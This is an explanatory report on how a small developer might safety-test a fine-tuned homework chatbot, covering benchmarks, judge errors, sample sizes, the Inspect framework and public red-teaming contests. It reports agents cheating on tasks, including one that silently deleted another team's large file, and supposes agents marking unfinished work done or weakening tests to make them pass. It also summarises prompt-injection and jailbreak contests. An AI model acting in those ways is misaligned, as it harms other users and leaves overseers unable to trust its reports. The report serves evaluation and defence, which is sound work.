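The Llama model in the first row is the closest to the homework chatbot. If pupils sent such a chatbot 100 harmful messages a day, and these were like the benchmark's prompts, it would give about seven harmful replies instead of five. *RefusalGuard* found a much more serious loss of safety after similar training. The smaller Qwen model, which started with a high rate of harmful replies, became considerably safer after the same maths training.

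Much of the apparent harm in the last two rows is probably the judge's error. Models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter often answered the safety questions the same way. Llama Guard 3, the judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions contains no instructions. A team that trusted the score might spend weeks repairing the model's refusals when the problem was that the model could no longer hold a conversation.

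The verdict on the maths-trained Llama model depended on the benchmark. At the end of training, it gave far fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of 500 clearly harmful prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. The same judge scored the replies both times. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have reached a confident conclusion without knowing that the other test supported the opposite one.

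Two judges can disagree because they measure different things. Llama Guard 3 checks replies for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model refused. As the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard 3 found fewer harmful replies, but SORRY-Bench's judge found that the model complied more often. Both results can be right, since a model can respond to a dangerous request without giving dangerous help, for example by explaining the risks. A developer should therefore decide which check its product needs. A homework chatbot that refuses a frightened pupil outright may pass one of these tests without giving the pupil the help they need.

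The studies also found different effects from longer training. Harmfulness stayed high or kept rising in Fraser and colleagues' models, but in most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models it rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. A small team should therefore test the exact version it plans to release, not an earlier save.

### How many replies are enough

Suppose that a model gives violating replies to a share p of n test prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of some larger set, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

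1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 75% on 440 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 440), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate on all requests of that kind probably lies between 71% and 79%. Differences between seeds add to this uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues gave the same 440 prompts to every version of their Llama model, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap between 73% and 82%.

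Results for a single category are much less certain. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in each category, so if a model fulfils seven of them, its true rate could be from about 40% to 89%. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, so at a violation rate of 5%, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points.

Very low rates need a different calculation. To reach AILuminate's top grade, a chatbot has to violate the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its replies. If its true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no violation in n replies would be 0.999 raised to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when:

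n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

A developer needs about 3,000 replies with no violations to be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one violation, it needs about 4,700 replies in all. A team that tries 100 prompts and sees no violations can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%.

The judge's mistakes make very low failure rates even harder to establish. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of acceptable replies, it would flag about 90 of 3,000 replies from a model that made no errors. The model's measured failure rate would be 3% instead of zero, and a person would have to read all 90 flagged replies to correct it.

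### What a rough yardstick can still show

Benchmarks are still useful because the worst effects of fine-tuning are often large. In the next table, the base model gives harmful replies to 5% of prompts. The table shows how high the fine-tuned model's rate must be for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Prompts put to each model | Rate after fine-tuning that the test would usually detect |
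|---|---|
| 100 | 17% |
| 440 | 10% |
| 1,200 | 7.8% |
| 12,000 | 5.8% |

These figures account for chance variation in prompts and replies, but not for variation between random seeds or errors in judging. Even so, a team with 440 prompts would usually notice if harmful replies doubled. It would often miss a rise as small as the one in the maths-trained Llama model, which would take about 2,700 prompts to detect reliably. The larger change matters more to a team of three deciding whether to release a chatbot.

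MLCommons argues that a common benchmark also helps buyers, because developers can test their own systems however they like, but customers need one repeatable measure for all of them. A school choosing between two homework chatbots would learn little from the companies' private tests, since either company could have chosen easier prompts or a more lenient judge. If one chatbot was graded Good and the other Poor on the same version of AILuminate, the difference would be hard to dismiss as noise. But a difference between Good and Very Good might mean only that two similar chatbots fell on either side of a threshold.

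### A minimum test for the homework chatbot

The homework company could get most of the benefit from a modest test with five steps.

1. Put the same 1,200 AILuminate demo prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the same system prompt and the temperature that pupils will get. Leave the filter off, since it would hide changes in the model. Then test the finished product with the filter on.
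2. Fine-tune three times with different seeds. At Hugging Face's estimate of $15 to $40 a run for slightly smaller models, this costs roughly $45 to $120.
3. Use two judges, one that looks for compliance and one that looks for harmful content.
4. Check that the replies make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the text harder to predict. Sorting the replies by length would also reveal a model that answers everything with one letter.
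5. Read a sample by hand, including replies on which the judges disagree and 100 that both judges passed.

The four models would give 4,800 replies in English. The company would need a comparable set of prompts in its other language, because both studies of fine-tuned models used only English. It should also add prompts that test its own rules, such as the limit on writing whole essays, because a general benchmark doesn't cover them.

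Using the same prompts for both models allows a more precise comparison than two separate percentages. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the fine-tuned model fails, and c the number on which only the base model fails. The fine-tuned model is clearly worse on prompts of this kind if:

b − c > 2 × √(b + c)

Suppose the first fine-tuned version fails on 40 prompts that the base model handled properly, and handles 15 that the base model failed. The net rise in failures is 25. This exceeds the threshold of about 15, which is twice the square root of the 55 changed results, so the decline is too large to attribute to chance. With 20 new failures and 12 repairs, the net rise of 8 would be below the threshold of about 11, and chance could explain it.

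Researchers can average results across seeds, but the company will release only one model. It needs results from several seeds so that it can choose the version with the fewest failures, which is a sensible way to choose. However, the lowest of three scores probably understates that version's true failure rate, because luck helped determine which version scored lowest. The company should test the chosen version again on another 1,200 of the practice prompts and rely on the second score.

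The hand-read sample gives a likely upper limit on how many harmful replies the judges missed. If none of the 100 sampled replies that both judges passed is harmful, the share of harmful replies among all 1,100 they passed is probably below 3%. That could still mean as many as 33 undetected failures. The team could read more of these replies, starting with self-harm and other subjects where a harmful reply would do the most damage.

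If the fine-tuned model is clearly worse, the company can try a method such as SafeLoRA. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA adjusts weight changes that point away from those the upstream developer made during safety training, to bring them into line. On the maths-trained Llama model, it reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the larger Qwen model, trained on science questions with worked reasoning, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The company would therefore have to repeat the test after using SafeLoRA.

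### When a benchmark wears out

MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice set. Doing so would make the set useless for predicting an official grade. MLCommons also doubts that anyone has much long-term incentive to cheat, but a company trying to win a school contract this term may have a short-term one.

A small developer can inherit this problem without doing anything wrong, because the upstream developer may have trained the base model on the practice prompts or close copies of them. The small developer has no easy way to find out. The same doubt applies to larger companies' scores. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

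A developer can roughly check a public benchmark score by rewording the prompts. The homework company could take 300 practice prompts, rewrite them the way a 14-year-old might type them, and give its chatbot both versions. If the chatbot failed on 3% of the originals and 9% of the rewritten ones, the public score would make it look safer than it is. The chatbot might have been trained on the originals, or it might handle teenage slang poorly. In either case, the company would have reason to trust the results from the rewritten prompts more.

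Benchmarks also become less useful as models get good at them. If nearly every chatbot gave almost no violating replies, the differences between their scores would be mostly due to chance. MLCommons expects to add or replace prompts as threats change, which keeps the test useful but makes old scores harder to compare with new ones.

### Long conversations and agents

Each AILuminate test sends one message and scores one reply, but a determined pupil can try again. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply on 2% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 30 different wordings would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never produce a harmful reply, however often a user rewords them. Still, a low failure rate per reply doesn't mean that few users will get a harmful one.

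Chat benchmarks also miss harm that a system does through its actions. The homework company might build an agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, to email teachers or record completed exercises. The agent could reply politely while marking unfinished work as done.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks that covers some of this behaviour and reports on 78 models. One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. A judge that read only the agent's messages could easily have missed the deletion.

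OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The four open-weight models, which are the kind a small developer is most likely to adapt, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. The test is fairly small, so a small gap between two scores is weak evidence of a real difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

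A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test of single messages can't reveal.

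The tracker can help a small developer choose a base model, but it can't show how fine-tuning has changed that model. Gray Swan tests the versions that model makers release. It keeps the test items private to stop them leaking into training data, so the homework company can't rerun the cheating test on its own version. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

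*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a public alternative for coding agents. It adds deliberate loopholes to an existing set of programming and command-line tasks. Software can detect when an agent uses one, so the test doesn't depend on a judge model or a human reader. Efroni released all the tasks, so a small developer can run them on its model before and after fine-tuning.

Those tasks suit a coding assistant better than a homework tutor, but the homework company could use the same method. It could give its agent an exercise to mark, let it edit the record of completed work, and check whether it ever changes the record without marking the exercise.

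## How much work remains when the evaluation software is free

A free evaluation framework saves a small developer from writing its own, which could take months. The team still has to choose tests, write prompts for its own rules, read replies and fix what fails. By a rough estimate, this work would take the homework company 74 hours for its first release, and the computing would cost less than $150.

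### One test, from installation to result

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024. Suppose the homework company wants to use it to find out whether fine-tuning has made its chatbot refuse harmless questions. A ready-made test exists. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* page describes 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse in most applications.

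If the company keeps its model in a Hugging Face account and has an access token, the test takes three commands:

```
pip install inspect-evals torch transformers
inspect eval inspect_evals/xstest --model hf/homework-co/chatbot --limit 50
inspect view
```

The first command installs Inspect, its collection of tests, and the software that runs the model. The second sends 50 prompts to the chatbot and grades the replies. The third opens the log in a web browser, where the team can read each prompt, reply, and grade. Once the short run works, the team removes the 50-prompt limit and runs the full test.

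The tests need little hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) page recommends 35 GB of free disk space and puts the memory needed for most tests at 0.5 GB. The chatbot needs much more memory, since the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB at the usual two bytes each. A team without a suitable graphics card can run Inspect tests on Hugging Face's machines using Evaljobs, a Hugging Face add-on that the institute lists.

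Suppose the full test shows that the chatbot refused 20 of the 250 safe prompts and answered 12 of the 200 unsafe ones. Inspect can't determine whether that is good enough, so the team has to decide. If one in ten of the chatbot's 20,000 daily messages were harmless but looked as alarming as the safe prompts, the chatbot would refuse about 160 harmless questions a day at the same 8% rate. The team might accept that, retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt. It would also have to read the 12 replies to unsafe prompts, because a reply about self-harm might be a stronger reason to delay the release than one about a mild insult.

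| Stage | What Inspect does | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a test | Supplies ready-made tests | Which harms matter most for its pupils |
| Question the model | Sends the prompts and collects the replies | Which system prompt, settings and filters to include |
| Grade the replies | Applies the scoring rule | What counts as a failure, and which judge model to trust |
| Record the results | Saves every prompt, reply and grade | Which replies a person should read |
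| Respond | Nothing | Whether to retrain, add a filter, narrow the product or release it |

Choices in the second row can change the score, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found when its members ran the same reading test on the same Llama model. The British and Singaporean institutes gave the model basic instructions, while the American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining the prompt. A ready-made test sends its prompts straight to the model, so the homework company has to add its own system prompt to learn how the finished chatbot would behave.

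The company needs its own test for the rule against writing whole essays. It can put the prompts in a spreadsheet, with a second column that describes an acceptable reply to each, and have a judge model compare the chatbot's replies with those descriptions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, Inspect's standard fact-grading scorer uses the model under test as the judge unless the developer names another. A beginner who overlooked this setting would have the chatbot grade its own replies.

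### What has grown around Inspect

The collection of ready-made tests grew faster than its maintainers could check it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) counted more than 70 evaluations eight months after publication. By May 2026, there were more than 120, containing over 200 separate tasks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package had become unsustainable. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories, and the collection only lists them.

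This change makes new tests easier to share but gives users more work. They have to download each listed test separately and install any other software it needs, using commands that Inspect Evals provides. Most quality checks now produce warnings for the user instead of blocking weak tests. A specialist can use these warnings, but a three-person team may not know which ones matter.

Even specialists have struggled with the quality of the tests. In a 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, which then managed the collection, summarised feedback from eight staff at the British and American government institutes. The staff reported tests that crashed, tools that were set up badly and failures that nobody noticed. Some users repeated the quality checks because they didn't trust the tests. Updates to other software could also break a test or quietly change how it worked.

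Inspect itself changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) came out on 20 May, and by 23 November the test collection needed version 0.3.285 or later. If the institute used every number in between, it released a new version about every three days. Both packages are still labelled beta. The homework company should therefore record which versions it used and use the same ones to compare a new chatbot with an old one.

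Finding the right test can take time too. An older listing, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals*, puts XSTest under "Knowledge", next to medical exams and general trivia. A team that needed XSTest would miss it if they looked only under "Safeguards", which covers subjects such as hazardous biology and attacks on AI agents.

In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it has built around Inspect. UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists five layers:

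- Evaluate covers the test framework.
- Isolate keeps risky test code away from other systems.
- Connect manages access to model providers and tracks costs.
- Run gives researchers a place to work, with data and computing power.
- Scale runs the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

The institute says the Playbook is for anyone building evaluation capability, including a single researcher. A company with one small chatbot would have little use for most of the layers after the first, unless it started building agents that run code or use other software.

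Tools for reading transcripts are more likely to help. A transcript is the full record of a conversation or of an agent's work, and it can show why a model failed as well as how often. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a free tool that searches many transcripts at once. The developer writes a question, such as "Did the assistant write the whole essay?", and a model answers it for every conversation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also recommends such tools, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how its staff used them to find agents that had cheated on its tests.

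Two more tools followed in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes Transect, introduced in October, which helps an evaluator follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check conclusions against the transcript. It would matter to the homework company only if the company built an agent. The other tool, optstop, ends a test early where the estimate is precise and continues where it is uncertain. This saves computing time, which is the cheapest part of the company's test.

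### Frameworks for other users

Singapore has built its tools for companies that test finished applications. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (version 1.0, January 2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through prompts. For each risk, it explains what to test and how to score the replies.

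Unlike Inspect's documentation, the kit helps with many of the decisions in the right-hand column of the table above. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. It advises teams to set a pass mark before seeing any results, so they aren't tempted to move it. A fine-tuned product should normally be at least as safe as its base model. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the pass mark is zero failures on the benchmark.

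The kit's companion software, Project Moonshot, runs the tests. According to IMDA's page for the general release, a developer can start the ready-to-run package with one command or connect it to the system that releases new versions of the product. Moonshot's first tests are for question-and-answer applications, so they suit a homework chatbot. Moonshot includes the AILuminate practice prompts and pairs them with a version of Llama Guard, which IMDA chose because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing its tests of undesirable content for Singapore and Southeast Asia.

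Litmus, a service for Singapore's government agencies, leaves users even less work. It supplies 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, which agencies can change. At the default mark, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass, although IMDA says even one failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation.

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains another widely used framework, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. It is mainly for researchers who compare language models on academic benchmarks. The homework company could use it to check whether fine-tuning had made the model worse at maths, but the company would still need other tests for most of its safety questions.

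| Framework | Intended users | Decisions it makes for them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Researchers and institutes that test advanced models | Few, though ready-made tests come with a scoring method |
| Project Moonshot, with the Starter Kit | Companies that test finished applications | Common risks, suggested tests and sample sizes, and ways to set a pass mark |
| Litmus | Singapore's government agencies | Prompts, categories and a default pass mark |
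| EleutherAI's harness | Researchers who compare models | Standard prompts and scoring for academic benchmarks |

Ready-made decisions can also be wrong. The Starter Kit states that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a developer would need roughly 92,000 to reach 99.99%. The error matters little for a homework chatbot, but a team without a statistician would probably not notice a more serious one.

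### The hours behind one release

The homework company could follow the five-step plan for detecting damage from fine-tuning, which requires 7,200 replies to AILuminate prompts. It would also give both the base model and the chosen version XSTest's 450 prompts and 400 prompts that it writes itself, half in each language. This adds 1,700 replies, for a total of 8,900.

If each reply is 300 tokens long and a rented graphics card produces 1,000 tokens a second by handling many prompts at once, generating the replies would take about 45 minutes. If two judge models each graded every reply, at a combined five judgements a second, grading would take another hour. Six hours of rental would leave time for loading the models, failed runs and a second round of tests. At $3 an hour, the rental would cost $18, plus the $45 to $120 for training three versions. A team that ran the prompts one at a time,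 at 30 tokens a second, would wait about a day for the replies.

Staff time is much harder to save. The next table assumes that one competent programmer, new to safety testing, does most of the work. It allows three minutes to write and check each prompt and one minute to read each reply. The team reads 600 replies, some chosen at random and others because the judges disagreed about them. The middle column assumes that the team uses a coding agent and follows a ready-made test plan.

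| Task | First release | First release with an agent and a test plan | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the software and connect the model | 8 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Choose tests and pass marks | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Write and check 400 prompts, then renew a fifth of them for a later release | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Run the tests and repair failed runs | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Read 600 replies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
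| Find causes, make fixes and test again | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Write up the results | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 74 hours | 43 hours | 30 hours |

The 74 hours would take one person nearly two working weeks. The total would rise to 94 hours if each prompt took six minutes, and fall to 58 if the chatbot needed no fixes. Installing the software and running the tests account for only 14 of the 74 hours, so the company would still have 60 hours of work even if those two tasks took no time.

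The best comparison with real projects comes from a 2025 pilot in Singapore, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation and IMDA matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used AI applications. The foundation reports that many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test and how took much of the time.

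The estimate of 74 hours falls within that range, but the comparison is loose. The pilot's testers were specialists, which should have made them faster than the homework company. But they worked on more complicated products, including hospital and banking systems, and often had to negotiate access to private data. The comparison therefore supports an estimate of tens of hours, but not the exact figure.

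The pilot also shows why free test sets save less time than expected. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks except to check content safety in products for the public. For most other purposes, they wrote or collected test data for each application. The AI Verify Foundation reports that human reviewers judged replies in 13 of the 17 cases, even though 14 used language models as judges.

The yearly workload depends on how often the company changes its chatbot. Four releases would take 164 hours, or about three hours a week. Monthly releases would take 404 hours, or nearly a full day each week, not counting time spent reviewing flagged messages. Testing alone could therefore make the residual work, r in the cost formula for shared tools, too large for a team that updates its model often.

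### Who runs these tests

Published figures on Inspect mostly describe the people who build it and a few well-known users. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to its code. After a three-month trial of Inspect, Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another specialist evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and government institutes use it too. These examples are good evidence that Inspect works for experts, but they don't show how many small developers run any tests.

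Download counts wouldn't answer the question either. A company whose publishing system reinstalls Inspect every night would account for 365 downloads a year, while a team that installed it once and used it to test four releases would account for one. The number of contributors is an even worse measure, because a developer can use Inspect for years without changing its code.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public catalogue of AI tools where users can describe their experience. Its entry for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect shows no use cases. This is weak evidence of low uptake, since many users may never have heard of the catalogue or have no reason to contribute to it.

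Model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, would be more informative. A researcher could draw 400 cards at random from the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and count how many report a safety test of the modified version, excluding scores copied from the base model. The margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points. The researcher would then have to contact some developers, because a team may test in private, and many of the models are experiments that nobody offers to the public.

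One startup's experience shows how a team can manage risks without measuring them. CREX makes software that turns hotels' bills and invoices into carbon emissions reports. IMDA's *Team CREX* describes how the company, which hadn't previously looked for risks systematically, joined a mentoring programme and used an early version of the Starter Kit. With help, it identified invented emission figures as the main danger, tied the model's answers to a verified database and had people check the results. But it was not yet formally tracking how often the model made things up, so it had no number to show customers.

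### Built for experts, but perhaps not only for them

Sceptics can point out that Inspect was not designed for small developers. Its lead developer, Allaire, wrote in *Case study* (2024) that it was meant to help researchers, safety organisations, governments and the makers of the most advanced models work together. The institute's priorities were cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that act on their own. A homework company must worry more about self-harm, bullying and cheating, and it gains little from a secure environment for testing a model's hacking ability.

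That argument is stronger for the test collection than for the framework. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot 400 questions and record the answers needs the same basic software as a government institute. The software isn't necessarily hard to use. *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example for AI*, written by a newcomer, reports that it seemed easy and saved writing routine code. That is one person's impression of an early version, and people who publish walk-throughs are probably more skilled and patient than most.

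Coding agents could remove much of the remaining difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its documentation in a form that language models can read, and offers a plug-in with instructions for agents on monitoring tests and reading logs. Hugging Face's coding agent can already launch fine-tuning jobs, and setting up XSTest is no harder. An agent could also turn the company's rules into draft prompts, though native speakers and teachers would still have to check the prompts.

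A team that can't judge the agent's work may end up with a test that runs but measures the wrong thing. The agent might leave out the system prompt or let the chatbot grade itself. If someone tells it to make the test pass, it might weaken the test instead of fixing the chatbot. The team can catch some of these mistakes by writing ten clearly unacceptable replies and ten good ones, then checking that the scorer scores the two groups differently. That takes less than an hour and requires no knowledge of the code.

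Test plans with default settings would help with decisions that an agent shouldn't make alone. A group of teachers, child-safety specialists and engineers could agree on a standard plan for school chatbots, with prompts, a judge model and pass marks. Each company would then need to test only its own additions. But local differences would limit how much work this saves. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), testers of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot found that whether borderline answers were acceptable depended on the country's culture and law. Without similar products for comparison, they also struggled to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded. A shared plan could supply that comparison if enough companies used it and published their results.

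In the estimate above, an agent and a test plan reduce the work for the first release from 74 hours to 43. Almost a third of the saving comes from spending less time writing prompts, while reading replies takes as long as before. Small teams therefore have more to gain from free test plans for their kind of product than from more features in the framework. Forty-three hours is still a lot for three people, but they could fit it into a month.

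### What a field trial would measure

Singapore already has part of what a trial would need. AI Verify Foundation asks participants in its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* to publish how they designed their tests, what difficulties they met and how much effort everyone put in. However, specialist firms carry out the tests and the results stay confidential, so the sandbox can't show what a team of three could manage alone.

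A better trial could give 90 small teams the same fine-tuned chatbot with several planted faults. For example, the chatbot might answer dangerous questions about self-harm in one language, refuse harmless questions about war and reply to some requests with a single letter. Researchers would randomly assign the teams to three groups of 30. The first group would work without special help, the second would get Inspect and its documentation, and the third would also get a coding agent and a test plan for school chatbots.

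Researchers would record the hours each team spent on each task, how many planted faults it found, how many false problems it reported and whether its fixes worked. Counting only completed tests would be misleading, because a team can finish a test and misunderstand the result. With 30 teams in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of teams found a given fault in one group and 75% in another.

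Three months later, the researchers could give each team an updated model and see which teams ran the tests again without a reminder. They would also ask whether teams whose chatbots had passed still read pupils' complaints and reviewed flagged messages, or had come to rely on the score.

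## Whether community red-teaming results carry over to other models

The kinds of failure that volunteers find in one AI model tend to appear in others. Individual attacks carry over less predictably, and an attack that works in one language may not work in another. A small developer can therefore use other people's results to decide what to test, but not to predict how often its own model will fail.

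### From a volunteer's chat to a reusable test

IMDA's 2024 challenge on cultural bias shows how a red-teaming exercise can become a shared tool. IMDA ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and partner institutes in nine Asian countries, and its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes each stage.

1. Recruit testers. The partner institutes helped to find 54 people, mostly experts in language and culture, who came to Singapore in November. Another 308 took part online in December.
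2. Define the failure. In workshops beforehand, testers from each country chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most. Gender, geography and social class were common choices, while India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance.
3. Set tasks. Testers wrote as ordinary users, once in English and once in their own language, to models whose names they couldn't see. They earned the most points for a biased reply to a single message, because short exchanges are easier to turn into a benchmark.
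4. Label the failures. The testers in Singapore flagged 2,209 replies, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased.
5. Publish. IMDA released the list of biases, its findings and the instructions for testers and annotators.
6. Build a test. IMDA planned to make a benchmark from the data, so that others could run the prompts on new models.

IMDA found labelling the hardest part, because annotators had to know the local culture and often struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". In the best-known result, annotators accepted 67.2% of the regional-language replies that testers had flagged as biased, and 49.2% of the English ones. IMDA treats this gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the percentages cover only flagged replies, so they don't show how often the models failed. Part of the gap may also come from differences in how strictly annotators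 marked, because people working with IMDA marked the English replies and an annotator from each country marked the rest.

### Four more exercises

The first large public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants tried 21 challenges over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 220 of them were community college students. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers found that the most successful attempts were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Innocent users could lead a chatbot into telling them what they wanted to hear.

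That finding matters for a homework chatbot, because pupils often arrive with a wrong answer. Sumability's *White House-Backed Contest Shows Leading AI Chatbots Are Still Vulnerable to Hacking* reports a 76% success rate on faulty maths questions, though it is a brief secondhand summary. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the organisers' report, drew a similar lesson in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions.

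In autumn 2024, NIST ran a pilot called ARIA, which tested seven applications from five organisations using fixed prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. For example, an application that gave away the ending of a television series represented one that leaked private information.

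ARIA's results also depended on the labelling. NIST (2025) lists 185 violations among 630 clear verdicts (29%) before calibration and 49 among 267 (18%) after. The two sets differ in size, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. A violation could also mean the application withheld something it should have shared.

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025. The testers tried to make AI agents break 44 rules, such as a rule to keep a secret. Gray Swan (2025) reports that attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most robust model and 6.49% with the least robust, an open-weight Llama model.

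Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether simulated applications would leak protected data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 22% to 48% of attempts in English and 26% to 59% in regional languages, depending on the type of attack. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's shares of chats or the 2024 shares of flagged replies.

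| Exercise | Testers | Systems tested | What they produced | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 8 models | 17,469 conversations | A "semi-public" dataset that doesn't name the vendors |
| Singapore, 2024 | 362 | 4 models | 3,222 accepted failures | List of biases, guides for testers and annotators |
| ARIA, 2024 | 457 enrolled for red-teaming | 7 applications | 508 labelled conversations from all three kinds of test | Test plan, instructions, questionnaires, interface code |
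| Gray Swan, 2025 | Thousands | 22 models | 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts | Public rankings; the sponsoring AI companies get the full data |
| Singapore, 2026 | More than 80 | 7 simulated applications on 2 models | Success rates for four types of attack | Findings and descriptions of the tasks |

### How to measure whether a failure carries over

Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts on model A, which fails on 500 of them, and publish those 500. A small developer then tries the 500 on model B, which is exactly as safe as A in that it would also fail on 500 of the original 10,000.

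If the two models' failures are unrelated, B will fail on only about 25 of the published prompts. If they share half their failures, B will fail on 250. Either way, B looks safer than A, but only because the testers selected 500 prompts that A had failed on. A low failure rate on old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safe.

A fairer measure compares B's failure rate on the published prompts with its rate on all the prompts:

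carry-over = (share of A's failures that B repeats) / (B's failure rate on all prompts)

A result of 1 means that A's failures don't help predict B's. In the example where half the failures are shared, the result is 50% / 5%, or 10, so the published list would find B's weak spots very efficiently. The calculation also requires the unsuccessful prompts, which a dataset of accepted failures leaves out.

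### What recurs, and what doesn't

Gray Swan's contest is strong evidence that the same kinds of failure carry over from one model to another. All 22 models, from several competing companies, failed on all 44 target behaviours. Five contestants tied at 924 unique successes, which is 44 × 21, so each probably succeeded at every behaviour on all but one model. But these skilled contestants may have found new prompts for each model, so the result doesn't show that the same prompts carry over.

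A joint test by national AI safety institutes gives a better comparison because it used the same prompts on two open-weight models. The test included more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and covered ten languages and five kinds of harm (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. In Kiswahili, the gap reached 31 percentage points in some categories, so a result from one model would have been a poor guide to the other.

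The same prompt can also give different results in different languages. The Canadian team found that a model was about as likely to fail in Cantonese and pass in English as to do the reverse. Translating a list of English failures would therefore miss many of the Cantonese ones.

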